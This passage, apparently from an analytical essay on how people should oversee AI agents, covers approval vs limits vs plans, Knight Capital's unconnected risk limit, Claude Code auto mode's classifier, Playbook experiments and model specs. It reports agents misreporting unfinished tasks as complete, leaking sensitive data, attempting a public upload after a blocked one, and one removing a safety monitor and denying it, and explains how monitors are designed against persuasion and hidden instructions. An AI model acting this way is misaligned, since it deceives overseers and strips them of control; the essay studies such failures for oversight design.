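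| Translation | She bans sending unpublished work outside the group, but the software turns this into a block on files labelled "confidential", and most drafts have no label | The provider of the agent |
| Compliance | The software holds the ban correctly, but the agent sends a draft anyway when a correspondent presses for it | The provider |
| Inspection | The log shows six forwarded manuscripts, and she never reads it | The leader, or the provider if nobody could read such a log |

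Translation and compliance failures look alike from outside, since in both a manuscript leaves the group against her written instructions. But better wording or a better format might fix a translation failure, while a compliance failure calls for a stronger barrier around the agent.

To limit these failures, Baum and colleagues set three requirements for the technology. It must let the leader express her reasons without reducing them to a checklist, let her judge the agent's conduct by those reasons, and put her revisions into effect promptly. They think current agents do not meet these requirements in any demanding sense, and they cite tests in which agents disclosed sensitive information and reported unfinished tasks as complete. They conclude that people should postpone deploying a high-risk agent if effective oversight of it needs an agenda and the technology cannot support one.

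### Answering for a harm nobody decided

The case for approving each action rested partly on responsibility, because a person who approves a harmful act has chosen it, while a person who only sets limits has not. If the correspondence agent leaks a confidential draft through an exchange no one foresaw, the leader and everyone else can truthfully say they never decided to send it.

Baum and colleagues reply with strict moral answerability, an idea that one of them, Maximilian Kiener, developed earlier. A person who is answerable owes certain people an explanation when they ask for one. Here, the collaborator whose draft leaked and a student who lost her supervision can both demand one from the leader. She might justify what happened by showing that the agent's conduct was right, or excuse it by admitting a fault in the agenda that she could not reasonably have known about. If she can do neither,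 she may deserve blame. Her answerability is strict because she owes the explanation whether or not she was at fault, much as some criminal offences require no proof of intention or negligence.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only if they had the opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and nobody has that opportunity when a harm is unforeseeable. Kiener accepts the principle but argues that the opportunity can come at two points. The leader did not have it at the moment of action. But people can also take precautions beforehand against a type of harm without foreseeing the particular case, and she had the opportunity to do so every time she wrote or revised the agenda.

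This answers part of the charge, since someone can owe an account of a harmful act even though no one decided on it. If a draft leaks, the collaborator may want only an honest explanation, an apology and a better rule. Answerability helps much less in Sparrow's case of the autonomous weapon, where the complaint was that nobody could justly be blamed. When the agenda was reasonable and everyone was careful, strict answerability provides an explanation but assigns no blame. Baum and colleagues also leave open who should pay compensation.

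A defender can say that this is how it should be, since people do not blame a careful surgeon for an unforeseeable death. That reply is fair if the precautions were real. But an organisation could write an agenda, schedule inspections and file the reports without affecting what the agent does. Baum and colleagues admit that their framework can only make such empty precautions easier to spot. It also does not fully remove the danger of a moral crumple zone, since an employer may dictate much of the agenda that an employee must answer for. As a partial remedy, they hold the provider fully answerable alongside the leader when the technology was at fault, so that neither party's responsibility reduces the other's.

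### Choosing between two errors before the battle

Some military writers prefer limits to approvals even for lethal force. Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argued in a July 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute that a last-minute human override is least reliable where the stakes are highest. In combat, time is short, information is poor, and a stressed operator often knows nothing that the system does not.

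In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers or a drone now see one that may carry explosives or may be harmless. Any way of deciding whether to attack will sometimes miss a real threat and sometimes hit innocent people, and reducing one kind of error increases the other.

Somebody has to settle beforehand how bad a wrongful strike is compared with a missed threat, because that determines how sure a force must be before it strikes. Let *p* be the probability that the van is a threat, *M* the harm of letting a real threat pass, and *W* the harm of a wrongful strike. Leaving bystanders aside, striking does less expected harm than holding fire only if *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, so *p* must exceed *W* / (*M* + *W*). A force that counts a wrongful strike as nine times as bad as a missed threat needs to be more than 90% sure, while one that counts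 them as equally bad needs to be only more than 50% sure.

Santoro argues that how to weigh one error against the other is a question of doctrine, law and political accountability. The answer should be set in the system's design and the rules of engagement, and should not vary with how tired a particular soldier is. This argument is persuasive because soldiers already fight under rules that settle such questions in advance, and a machine can apply a threshold more consistently than a platoon can.

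The same is less clearly true of *p*, which a person or machine has to estimate on the spot. Santoro answers that the cues people use, such as the van's timing and movements, can go into a model if they are systematic enough to guide a person. If they are not, the person is relying on intuition, which is a poor basis for a decision to kill.

One objection is that combat keeps producing situations unlike anything in the training data. Santoro replies that if a model built on extensive operational data cannot make sense of a situation, one person under extreme pressure will probably do no better. Santoro adds that a rule someone thought through calmly is worth more at such moments than at any other time.

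The reply holds when the person sees only what the system sees, which is the case Santoro's claim addresses. It fails when the person knows something else, such as that a wedding is taking place in the next village. It also compares only two ways of making the decision and omits the option of not striking. A person who cannot make sense of a scene may at least notice that they can't, whereas a model can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar scene. The safest rule to set in advance for novel cases may be to hold fire and ask, which is itself a limit, provided the system can recognise that a case is novel.

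Santoro would still have operators in the field watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a drift in the pattern of attacks, and step in when they see them. For accountability, he would extend military justice's distinctions between mistake, negligence and intent to the people who design, buy and deploy the system. An engineer who ignored a known flaw would be held more responsible than one who followed sound procedure. *Meaningful human command* (2023) makes a related proposal for "advance control directives", which people would draw up before an autonomous weapon is in use so that moral and legal responsibility for it is clear.

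### A trading limit with nothing behind it

Securities trading has used limits set in advance for years, because orders move too fast for a person to approve each one. The US market access rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that reject orders before they enter the market if they would take a customer or the firm past a pre-set credit or capital threshold, or if they look mistaken because of their price, size or duplication of earlier orders. The broker must keep these financial controls under its direct and exclusive control, so it cannot leave them to a customer. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them annually.

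Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, was already subject to this rule when it lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's router took a customer's order, split it into smaller ones, and sent them to exchanges until it had filled the original. A function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 was still on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the part of the code that told this function when an order was full, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software used the same signal that had once switched on the old function. When trading opened, 212 small customer orders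 reached the eighth server, which sent out orders for them over and over.

In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

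Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. At that morning's average rate, the position would have reached $2 million in about one second. Even a limit a hundred times higher, if connected, would have halted the router in under two minutes.

Knight relied on people instead. Its main risk monitor showed positions but not the limits, gave no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the position growing but could not quickly tell where it came from. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent employees 97 e-mails that pointed to the fault, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven working servers, which set off the old function on those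 as well.

In Baum and colleagues' terms, the unconnected ceiling was a translation failure. An inspection failure preceded it. In its reviews, Knight had checked that its existing controls worked but had not considered what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. A mistake with test data had cost the firm nearly $7.5 million the previous October, and Knight had responded by fixing only the system involved.

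Knight's loss is also relevant to the objection from novelty. Nobody had foreseen this combination of an old function, a reused signal and a missed server, but a cap on total exposure works whatever the cause. Trading suits such caps unusually well, though, because exposure is a number that a computer can check before each order, and a wrongly rejected order usually does little harm.

### Claude Code's auto mode

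Most of what a coding agent can damage has no such number. The same command to delete a folder may be what the user asked for or a disaster. Anthropic addresses this in its coding agent, Claude Code, with a setting called auto mode, in which a second AI model judges the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several of its plans would start in auto mode from 14 August 2026. Auto mode has since become the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

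Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a fixed order of checks for each action. Rules written by the user or an organisation come first, and can allow an action, forbid it or force a prompt. The software then allows most read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder. Nearly everything else goes to the second model, the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the commands the agent wants to run, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that an agent might otherwise talk the classifier into a bad decision. The maintainer in the AISI incident had no such protection from the agent's invented identities. The classifier also does not receive the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, where an attacker could hide instructions.

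Its limits are either soft or hard. Soft limits cover actions such as deploying to a live system or overwriting shared code history. The user can lift one by naming the exact action, so "clean up the repo" does not authorise overwriting the history. Nothing the user says can lift a hard limit. The built-in one covers data exfiltration, or sending code, secrets or other sensitive data outside the trusted environment. A user who wants that done has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked it and asked the user what to do.

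People write these limits in ordinary language. Anthropic advises organisations to describe their trusted systems as they would to a new engineer, which resembles Baum and colleagues' idea of an agenda. Ordinary language also leaves room for translation failures. If a user says "don't push" during a session, the classifier enforces that limit by rereading the conversation, so the limit can be lost if the software shortens a long conversation and drops the message. For a firm guarantee, the user has to add a rule that blocks the action before it reaches the classifier.

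When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. An agenda needs this kind of escalation trigger, which responds to a pattern, since repeated blocks suggest that either the agent keeps trying to exceed its limits or the classifier lacks information. The trigger only works if someone is there to respond. In an unattended run with no way to prompt anyone, the software refuses the blocked action and the agent carries on with the rest of its work.

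Anthropic also had to choose in advance between two errors, blocking harmless actions and allowing dangerous ones, much as Santoro recommends. The classifier works in two stages, a quick filter that errs towards blocking and a slower review of whatever the filter flags. In an early test, the review cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The dangerous actions were a set of only 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it.

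Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, and in a trial it stopped far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

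## The case for a person who chooses the goal and the plan

An AI agent can respect every limit and still do the wrong job. For example, a coding agent in auto mode might spend a night speeding up a program that its user was about to replace, without running any command the classifier had reason to block. People who start from this problem think a person should work at the policy level and let the machine work out the steps.

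One reason for a person to choose the goal and the plan is that some choices have no answer for a machine to find. The research leader's correspondence agent can't look up whether her own work or her students should come first. Making these choices herself also saves time overall, because she might need an hour to settle that priority, but it then shapes hundreds of replies.

### Five ways to delegate

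In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller considered soldiers who have to direct unmanned vehicles while doing something else, such as searching a building or avoiding fire, and so have no attention to spare for steering. Miller proposed that they delegate to the vehicles the way people delegate to each other, and distinguished five kinds of instruction.

| Instruction | Example | What the machine has to do | Level |
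|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Put this airfield out of use | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't | Policy |
| Full or partial plan | Fly an airfield-denial mission | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report that it can't | Policy |
| Negative constraint | Do not fly through this valley | Avoid the action or state, or report that it can't | Constraint |
| Positive constraint, or "stipulation" | Meet at this point after the attack | Include the action or state, or report that it can't | Policy, down to action |
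| Priorities | Reconnaissance matters more than weather reports | Get the best result by those priorities | Policy |

An operator who gives a machine only a plan is responsible for whether that plan achieves the goal. If the goal is to make a runway unusable and the first attack fails, a machine that was given the goal has to try something else, but a machine that was given only the plan has already done what its operator asked. However, an operator who states only the goal also lets the machine choose the means, some of which may be unacceptable.

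Stipulations are the hardest to classify. An operator can stipulate a meeting point, which is part of a plan, but an operator who stipulates every turn is flying the aircraft again.

Miller calls the last kind of instruction a "policy", which is narrower than the policy level as a whole. Such a policy suits a supervisor who must give orders long before the event, for circumstances that nobody can list in advance.

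### Calling a play

Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, observed that people rarely supervise machines as flexibly as they supervise each other. They proposed an interface called Playbook, named after a sports team's book of set moves. A coach calls a play by name, and the players, who all know it, decide how to carry it out.

Miller describes a prototype for planning missions with unmanned combat aircraft. The operator first picks one of three plays, such as airfield denial. The software and the operator share a model of the task, which specifies that this play needs a flight in, an attack and a flight out, and perhaps an attack on air defences. The software then prompts the operator to mark a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point on a map.

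The operator can then press "Finish Plan", and the planning software completes the plan by choosing the aircraft and the route, or reports that the mission is impossible, for example because the target is too far away for the fuel. An operator who wants more control can open the inbound flight and specify formation or dispersed flying, an altitude limit on take-off or particular aircraft. At the lowest level of detail, five selections were enough to produce a workable plan for several aircraft.

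### Testing Playbook with teams of robots

Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, tested a simple version of Playbook in a computer game called RoboFlag. Each participant supervised a team of up to eight simulated robots and tried to capture the flag of an equally large opposing team. Depending on the experiment, participants could send a robot to a chosen point, call an automated play, or do both.

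In the first experiment, participants could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. The delegation interface raised the success rate and shortened missions. In the second experiment, people did best when they could use both plays and manual control, though they reported a slightly higher workload. That result supports giving people plans to choose from without limiting them to those plans.

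The third experiment compared eight interfaces. According to Furukawa in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface*, they differed in the size of an instruction and the number of robots it reached. An instruction could be a single destination, a play such as "patrol border", or a "super-play" such as "offense" that directs several robots together. It could reach one robot, all of them, or a number the participant chose. Four interfaces fixed both the size and the number of robots. Three let participants choose the number of robots, and the last let them choose the size as well.

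Participants performed better with the flexible interfaces when they supervised four robots, but not when they supervised eight. They also reported more workload when they could only set destinations than when they had automated plays, and this result is the most directly relevant to the case for the policy level.

Furukawa suspected that with eight robots, the effort of choosing among so many options had cancelled the benefit, and tested this by simulating an operator's mental work. Over a thousand runs for each interface, the most flexible one produced a high workload, especially with eight robots. But Furukawa built the model on the assumption that choosing takes longer when there are more options, so the simulation shows that the explanation fits the data without confirming it.

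Even the favourable results come from a game, RoboFlag. In *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, a design paper that Parasuraman co-wrote, Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007) said that RoboFlag had only partially validated the idea and called for tests in realistic military scenarios. RoboFlag measured whether people won and had no bystanders, so it also could not show whether a winning plan had done harm.

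### Commander's intent and management by objectives

Armies have long experience of delegating to people who may soon be out of reach. In US military doctrine, an order comes with the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the situation the commander wants at the end. Subordinates use it when the plan breaks down. Suppose a company has orders to hold a bridge so that the enemy cannot cross the river, but the enemy starts crossing at a ford two miles upstream. If the company knows the purpose of the order, it can move to the ford instead of staying at the bridge.

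Miller and colleagues built a numerical version of this for a battlefield communications network that could not carry every message at once. Commanders wrote rules that gave each kind of request an importance between 0 and 1. A request for weather information might get 0.2, but 0.8 if it came from a reconnaissance task and concerned a particular satellite and division. The software checked each incoming request against the rules, usually from the most specific to the most general, and used the importance from the first one that matched.

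Superior officers could also have priorities, and each could specify how to combine them with those from below. In one of Miller's examples, a commander rates a request at 0.9. The next officer up rates it at 0.5 and overrules the commander. The officer above that rates it at 0.7 and averages this with the 0.5, so the request's final priority in the network is 0.6.

These numbers specify how much something matters but not why. A signaller who knows that reconnaissance has priority because an attack is due at dawn will relax the rule once the attack is over, whereas the 0.8 stays in force until somebody changes it.

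Management theory includes a similar arrangement, usually called management by objectives. Baum and colleagues recount that Peter Drucker advised managers who delegate a complex task to set goals and constraints beforehand, stay out of the work, and assess the results afterwards.

Miller is encouraged by this history, especially the history of warfare. It is a good reason to expect that delegation can work, but it is weaker evidence about delegating to machines, because nearly all of the subordinates were human.

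### Checking that the machine has understood

A manager who is unsure whether a new employee has understood an objective can ask, "Do you see why this matters?" The answer is informative because the two share training. Baum and colleagues regard the loss of this check as the most important difference between delegating to a person and delegating to an AI agent. The agent may answer very well, perhaps better than the employee would, but its answer is a less reliable guide to what it will do later.

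Principal-agent theory in economics deals with delegation to people who cannot be fully observed. Its tools include reporting duties and limits on authority, which carry over to AI agents. The theory also assumes that subordinates have their own interests, which an employer can align with the job through incentives. For AI agents, Baum and colleagues replace that assumption with the risk that the agent has picked up dispositions that depart from its instructions, and a bonus will not correct those dispositions.

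Playbook avoided most of this difficulty by keeping its vocabulary small. "Airfield denial" meant the same thing to the operator and the planning software because somebody had defined every part of it. Freedy and colleagues noted that the doctrine, jargon and tactics of the field limit what people can tell such a machine. By contrast, the research leader can ask for anything from an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language, but the two have no agreed definition of "be generous to students".

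She can still ask the agent to restate the goal and propose a plan, which would show that it had taken "students" to mean only her doctoral students. But she wouldn't learn whether it will keep to the plan when a persistent journalist wants the same slot. A better test is to give it last month's mail and see whom it would have turned away.

Changing a plan creates another chance for misunderstanding. *Who Keeps the Spec Honest?* (Eisele, 2026) describes a shopping-cart example built with a coding agent, in which a design decision changed from 30 days to 90. Every requirement stayed linked to its test and all the tests still passed, but they were testing the old decision. Anyone who looked only at the plan and the test results would have thought the change had been made.

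### The user's plan and the developer's values

The research leader chooses a plan for one job. The company that trained the model her agent runs on has also made choices at the policy level, by deciding what the model should value in every job. When her instructions don't cover a situation, what the agent does depends on both her plan and those values.

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the change on the grounds that, as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment where their instructions give no guidance, while staying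 faithful to human intent and oversight.

OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the approach. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets boundaries and trains the models to respect them. Companies that build applications on the models direct them within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. If the research leader's agent ran on an OpenAI model, she would be the third to decide what it should care about, after OpenAI and the company that built the application.

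*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which the Spec tries to avoid two mistakes. The first is following instructions only literally, which makes a model least useful in cases its users did not anticipate. The second is privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which takes the decision away from them, "risking paternalism or worse". So if a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but it should not treat its prediction that they will have second thoughts as a decision they have already made.

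For example, if the leader tells the correspondence agent to decline every meeting in May, it can remind her that a student's thesis is due that month. If she still wants the month clear, it should decline the meetings.

On this approach, the developer leaves many decisions to the user. OpenAI defended that position in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published before the revision. The company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If it trained them to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for everyone who uses them.

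The argument is good, but the developer still cannot be neutral, because someone has to choose the fixed boundaries and the defaults, and most users never change a default. Mowshowitz gives a small example from the new version of the Spec. The principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions used to be at the root level, where only the Spec has authority. It is now at the user level, so a user can explicitly switch it off. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports an AI model's view that it makes little practical difference because users could already do much the same.

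The developer's choices also have much wider effects than the user's. A poor plan for the research leader's mail affects a few dozen people, one of whom will probably complain to her. A poor default affects the same kind of decision in every job the model does, and she would have trouble distinguishing it from bad luck. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they do little to teach a model what to do in hard cases.

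AI developers around the world have begun to publish model specs, but *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance on how to write them. Publishing values also doesn't ensure that models adopt them. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" its Model Spec. Experiments are needed to determine how far stated values carry over to unfamiliar situations.

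### A harmful step inside a sound plan

Critics of this placement object that harm usually comes from the details, which the person has left to the software. Suppose an operator calls an airfield denial mission, marks the four points and presses "Finish Plan", and the software sends the aircraft low over a crowded refugee camp. The operator chose a lawful target and a sensible mission, so none of the operator's decisions was wrong.

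Miller's prototype was open to this objection because it accepted plans and stipulations but not yet negative constraints. An operator could tell the aircraft where to go but had no command to keep them out of an area.

With AI agents, the person may not learn of the step even afterwards. Constantin mentions OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A person who had given that agent a reasonable task and read its account of the work would have seen nothing wrong.

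The objection is weakest where something else reliably checks the steps, as when a mathematician chooses an approach to a proof and a computer verifies each line. Few other kinds of work have such a checker. Where there is none, a person can partly make up for it by reading the machine's detailed plan before it starts, provided they notice the plan's flaws. Experiments on plan review have tested whether people do.

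In Miller's account, a supervisor who delegates still keeps overall responsibility and has to know what the subordinate can and cannot do. Where there is doubt, the supervisor should give more explicit instructions and watch more closely, and can require the subordinate to check in before particular actions.

This reply still defends having a person choose the goal and the plan, but no longer as sufficient on its own. The operator also needs limits and some idea of where the danger lies, which is hard to have about steps the machine has not yet chosen. Miller also concedes that a poorly trained or mismatched subordinate can create more work than it saves. A supervisor who must check most of the details would be better off not delegating.

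Parasuraman, who helped develop Playbook, and his colleagues Barnes and Cosenzo argued in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (2007) that where lives or safety are at risk, a person should take part in the decision as it develops and also make the final choice. They cite the US Army's THAAD system for shooting down ballistic missiles, which automates much of the detection, analysis and choice of response but leaves the operator in control of carrying it out.

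One reason given for keeping a human override in combat is that the commander's goals may change. If the commander agrees to a ceasefire while an aircraft is halfway through a sound plan, someone has to be able to call the aircraft back.

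## The case for working at several levels and moving between them

A commander who calls back an aircraft after a ceasefire moves, for one decision, from choosing goals to deciding an action. Many researchers and AI companies now think people should routinely supervise AI agents this way. They think no single level is enough, because approving every action wears people out, limits don't cover situations nobody foresaw, and a sound plan can contain a harmful step. A person should keep some control at every level and shift the balance according to the risk of an action, how easily someone could undo it, and how well the machine has done so far.

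### Oversight at chosen points, and autonomy that an agent earns

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, comes with a companion report that gives ten principles for managing AI agents. Principle 10, on human oversight, starts from the claim that people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long chains of them. It asks for human decisions at defined points, which depend on the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. A person can take part in four ways:

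- approving an action at a checkpoint before the agent takes it
- monitoring the agent while it runs, with the power to step in
- reviewing a batch of finished actions together
- relying on a second AI system to do some of the checking, as in Claude Code's auto mode

The organisation that uses the agent picks the combination of methods. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works in a web browser, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

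Singapore's framework for agents lists four things that should bring in a person: high stakes, irreversibility, outlier behaviour, and any boundary the user has set. Outlier behaviour matters because it can occur in work that nobody thought risky. If a correspondence agent has booked meetings without problems all year and then books forty in an hour, it needs attention, even though each booking is trivial.

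Under Principle 10, organisations can also relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, so that it earns autonomy rather than starting with it. How much proof that takes depends on the action. If an agent has completed *n* similar actions without a failure, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Three hundred meeting bookings without a failure therefore support a failure rate below 1%, which is good enough for meetings. For payments that could each lose $100,000, a 1% failure rate would still mean an expected loss of $1,000 per payment. At two such payments a month, the agent would also need more than 12 years to reach 300. Agents can therefore earn autonomy quickly only on frequent actions, where mistakes tend to do less harm.

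The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed a failure and that future cases will be like past ones. If reviewers miss half of the failures, a clean record is much weaker evidence. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats the model, the software around it and the environment it works in as one system, so a record built with one version is weaker evidence about the agent after an upgrade.

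Zhu and Cai propose a standard, "justified delegation", under which an organisation should widen what an agent may do only where there is evidence that its authority is bounded, failures will be detected, recovery is safe and human control is well judged, among other things. They also separate three changes that people often lump together as "more autonomy". The research leader gives her agent more authority if she lets it send replies as well as draft them, more persistence if she runs it all term instead of for an afternoon, and closer ties to the outside world if she connects it to the group's bank account. A good record after one of these changes is poor evidence about the others.

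Osmani, a software engineer, reaches a similar rule from practice in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026). The rule is to ask how much autonomy each task deserves and what checking would justify that much.

### Passing a task back and forth

Aviation researchers studied moving control between person and machine decades before AI agents existed. In adaptive automation, a task passes back and forth between the two during the work, and either may start the handover. This was meant to keep a pilot's workload manageable while avoiding the inattention that sets in when a machine does the same job for hours.

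*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) reports the best-known test. Participants in a simple flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand for three half-hour sessions while an automated system looked after the engines. The automation sometimes missed an engine fault, which the participants had to notice. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes and then gave it back. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly did so. A control group left the task automated throughout.

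*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) reports the same team's earlier results with this design. During the first 40 minutes, all the groups caught only about 35% of the faults that the automation missed. After the ten minutes of manual work, the two adaptive groups caught about 62% and the control group about 30%. Experienced pilots did better overall but showed the same pattern. The gain faded with time, but a second manual period renewed it in a further experiment.

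This is encouraging for anyone who wants a person to work mostly at the higher levels, because it suggests that an occasional spell at the action level makes them a better monitor afterwards. But the 1993 experiment had only 18 participants without flight experience, split between three groups, and later work did not fully confirm its result. Jones (2007), in *Effect of Repeated Function Allocation and Reliability on Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, tested 54 undergraduates with five-minute manual periods. They caught more faults while they had the task, but the improvement did not last once the automation resumed, possibly because five minutes is too short.

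The simulated automation also failed often enough for researchers to calculate a detection rate for every ten minutes, whereas an office agent might make one serious mistake in a month. As Hilburn notes in *Dynamic Decision Aiding*, most of the early evidence came from control and monitoring tasks, where a fault shows up on a dial. The equivalent for the research leader, answering her own mail for an hour each week, would probably remind her what students ask for, but we can't infer from studies of engine gauges that she would then spot an unfair refusal.

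*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 later studies that compared adaptive automation with manual work or a fixed level of automation. Adaptive automation reduced workload by about 0.5 standard deviations. It improved performance by about 0.35 and safety measures, such as noticing critical events, by about 0.3. The safety estimate is uncertain (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55), and most of those measures were laboratory stand-ins for accidents.

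### Who should start the change

A person who can take over a task or hand it off at will keeps the most authority. In one experiment in Morrison's collection, participants could switch on the automatic steering themselves in some sessions. In others, the computer switched it on at times another participant had chosen, so that only the source of the decision differed. Switching appeared to reduce performance slightly in both cases, but less when participants made the choice themselves.

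Tired people can be bad at choosing when to hand over control, though. In another of the experiments, participants worked for 100 minutes and could hand over the steering during two 20-minute periods. Their average error in managing fuel rose from 522 gallons in the first period to 1,178 in the second, yet their use of the automation fell from 280 seconds to 168. People varied so much that this fall could be chance, but the participants with the largest errors in the second period seldom used the automation. A research leader who is far behind on her work may likewise be unlikely to change her agent's settings.

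The machine can start the change instead. Parasuraman (2009) describes an experiment in which the computer measured how well each operator noticed changes on a crowded display, and used the result to decide when to switch on an aid that recognised targets. This spares the operator a decision, but the help can come too late, since performance has to drop first, and it can feel like a reprimand. Johnson found that triggers based on the operator's state, such as workload, gave the largest gains, followed by triggers based on events in the outside world. Triggers based on performance gave the smallest and least consistent gains.

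A schedule is predictable, needs no judgment, and does not rely on a tired supervisor to remember it. In the engine experiments, a manual period at a fixed time helped about as much as one triggered by poor monitoring. But a fixed schedule does not adjust to circumstances, so the research leader's hour of manual mail may fall on the day of a grant deadline, when she will rush it or skip it.

These faults differ enough that a designer can use one trigger to make up for another's weaknesses. A schedule works well for keeping the person attentive, and an event, such as a request to pay a new supplier, works well for bringing them in when there is danger. The person should also be able to step in at any time, but safety cannot depend on them remembering to.

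### What Claude Code users do as they gain experience

In February 2026 Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of how people supervise agents at work, based on millions of interactions. Some of its figures look like good news for people who want supervisors to move between levels. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns against 5%. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

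Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions among experienced users as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is a move from management by consent to management by exception. The rise in interruptions is also evidence that experienced users don't simply stop paying attention.

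Experienced users' more frequent interruptions are weak evidence that they supervise better. A user who approves each step can also stop the agent by turning down a request. Anthropic reported a month later that Claude Code users approve 93% of prompts, so they turn down about 7%. A fair comparison would add those refusals to new users' interruptions, and the total might match or exceed the figure for experienced users. Interruptions would also rise if people switched to automatic approval without becoming more careful, because interrupting would be their only remaining way to stop the agent.

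Many interruptions had little to do with catching mistakes. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped Claude because they had enough help to carry on alone. If these shares hold for experienced users, those users interrupted with context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

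Habit and selection could also explain part of the shift. According to the study, as reprinted in The Greek Courier (2026), Claude Code then required manual approval by default, so part of the change may reflect users setting the product up the way they like it. People who stay for 750 sessions probably also differ from those who gave up after ten. Auto mode became the default in August, so users now get fewer prompts without changing a setting, and the February figures describe a choice that most new users no longer face.

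Data from Anthropic's interface for developers also raise doubts about whether people move their attention towards harder work. Some form of human oversight covered 87% of agents' actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks aren't necessarily riskier, however, and the study can't settle the question because it did not measure which harmful actions got through. To measure that, researchers would have to plant known mistakes in the agents' work and see which ones users stop.

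The agent also hands decisions back to people on its own. Claude stopped to ask a question more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it requested approval before acting. These stops are useful, but an agent will not stop when it is wrong and confident that it is right.

### Sorting ten actions of an office agent

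If the research leader extends her correspondence agent to run the whole office, she could sort its work by how much harm a mistake could do and whether someone could undo it. The software would then apply a rule to some actions without her, while she would read about others afterwards in a weekly digest and decide on the rest before the agent acts.

| Action | Stakes | Can someone undo it? | Where it goes |
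|---|---|---|---|
| File incoming mail | Low | Yes | Rule: allow |
| Book a free slot in her calendar | Low | Yes | Rule: allow |
| Order supplies under $100 | Low | Usually, by returning them | Rule: allow, with a monthly cap |
| Answer a routine question about a course | Low | No, but a correction is easy | Digest: a sample of replies |
| Decline a student's request to meet | Low each time, high as a pattern | Yes, for some days | Digest: refusals counted by group |
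| Pay a known supplier's invoice that matches an order | Medium | Usually | Digest: every payment |
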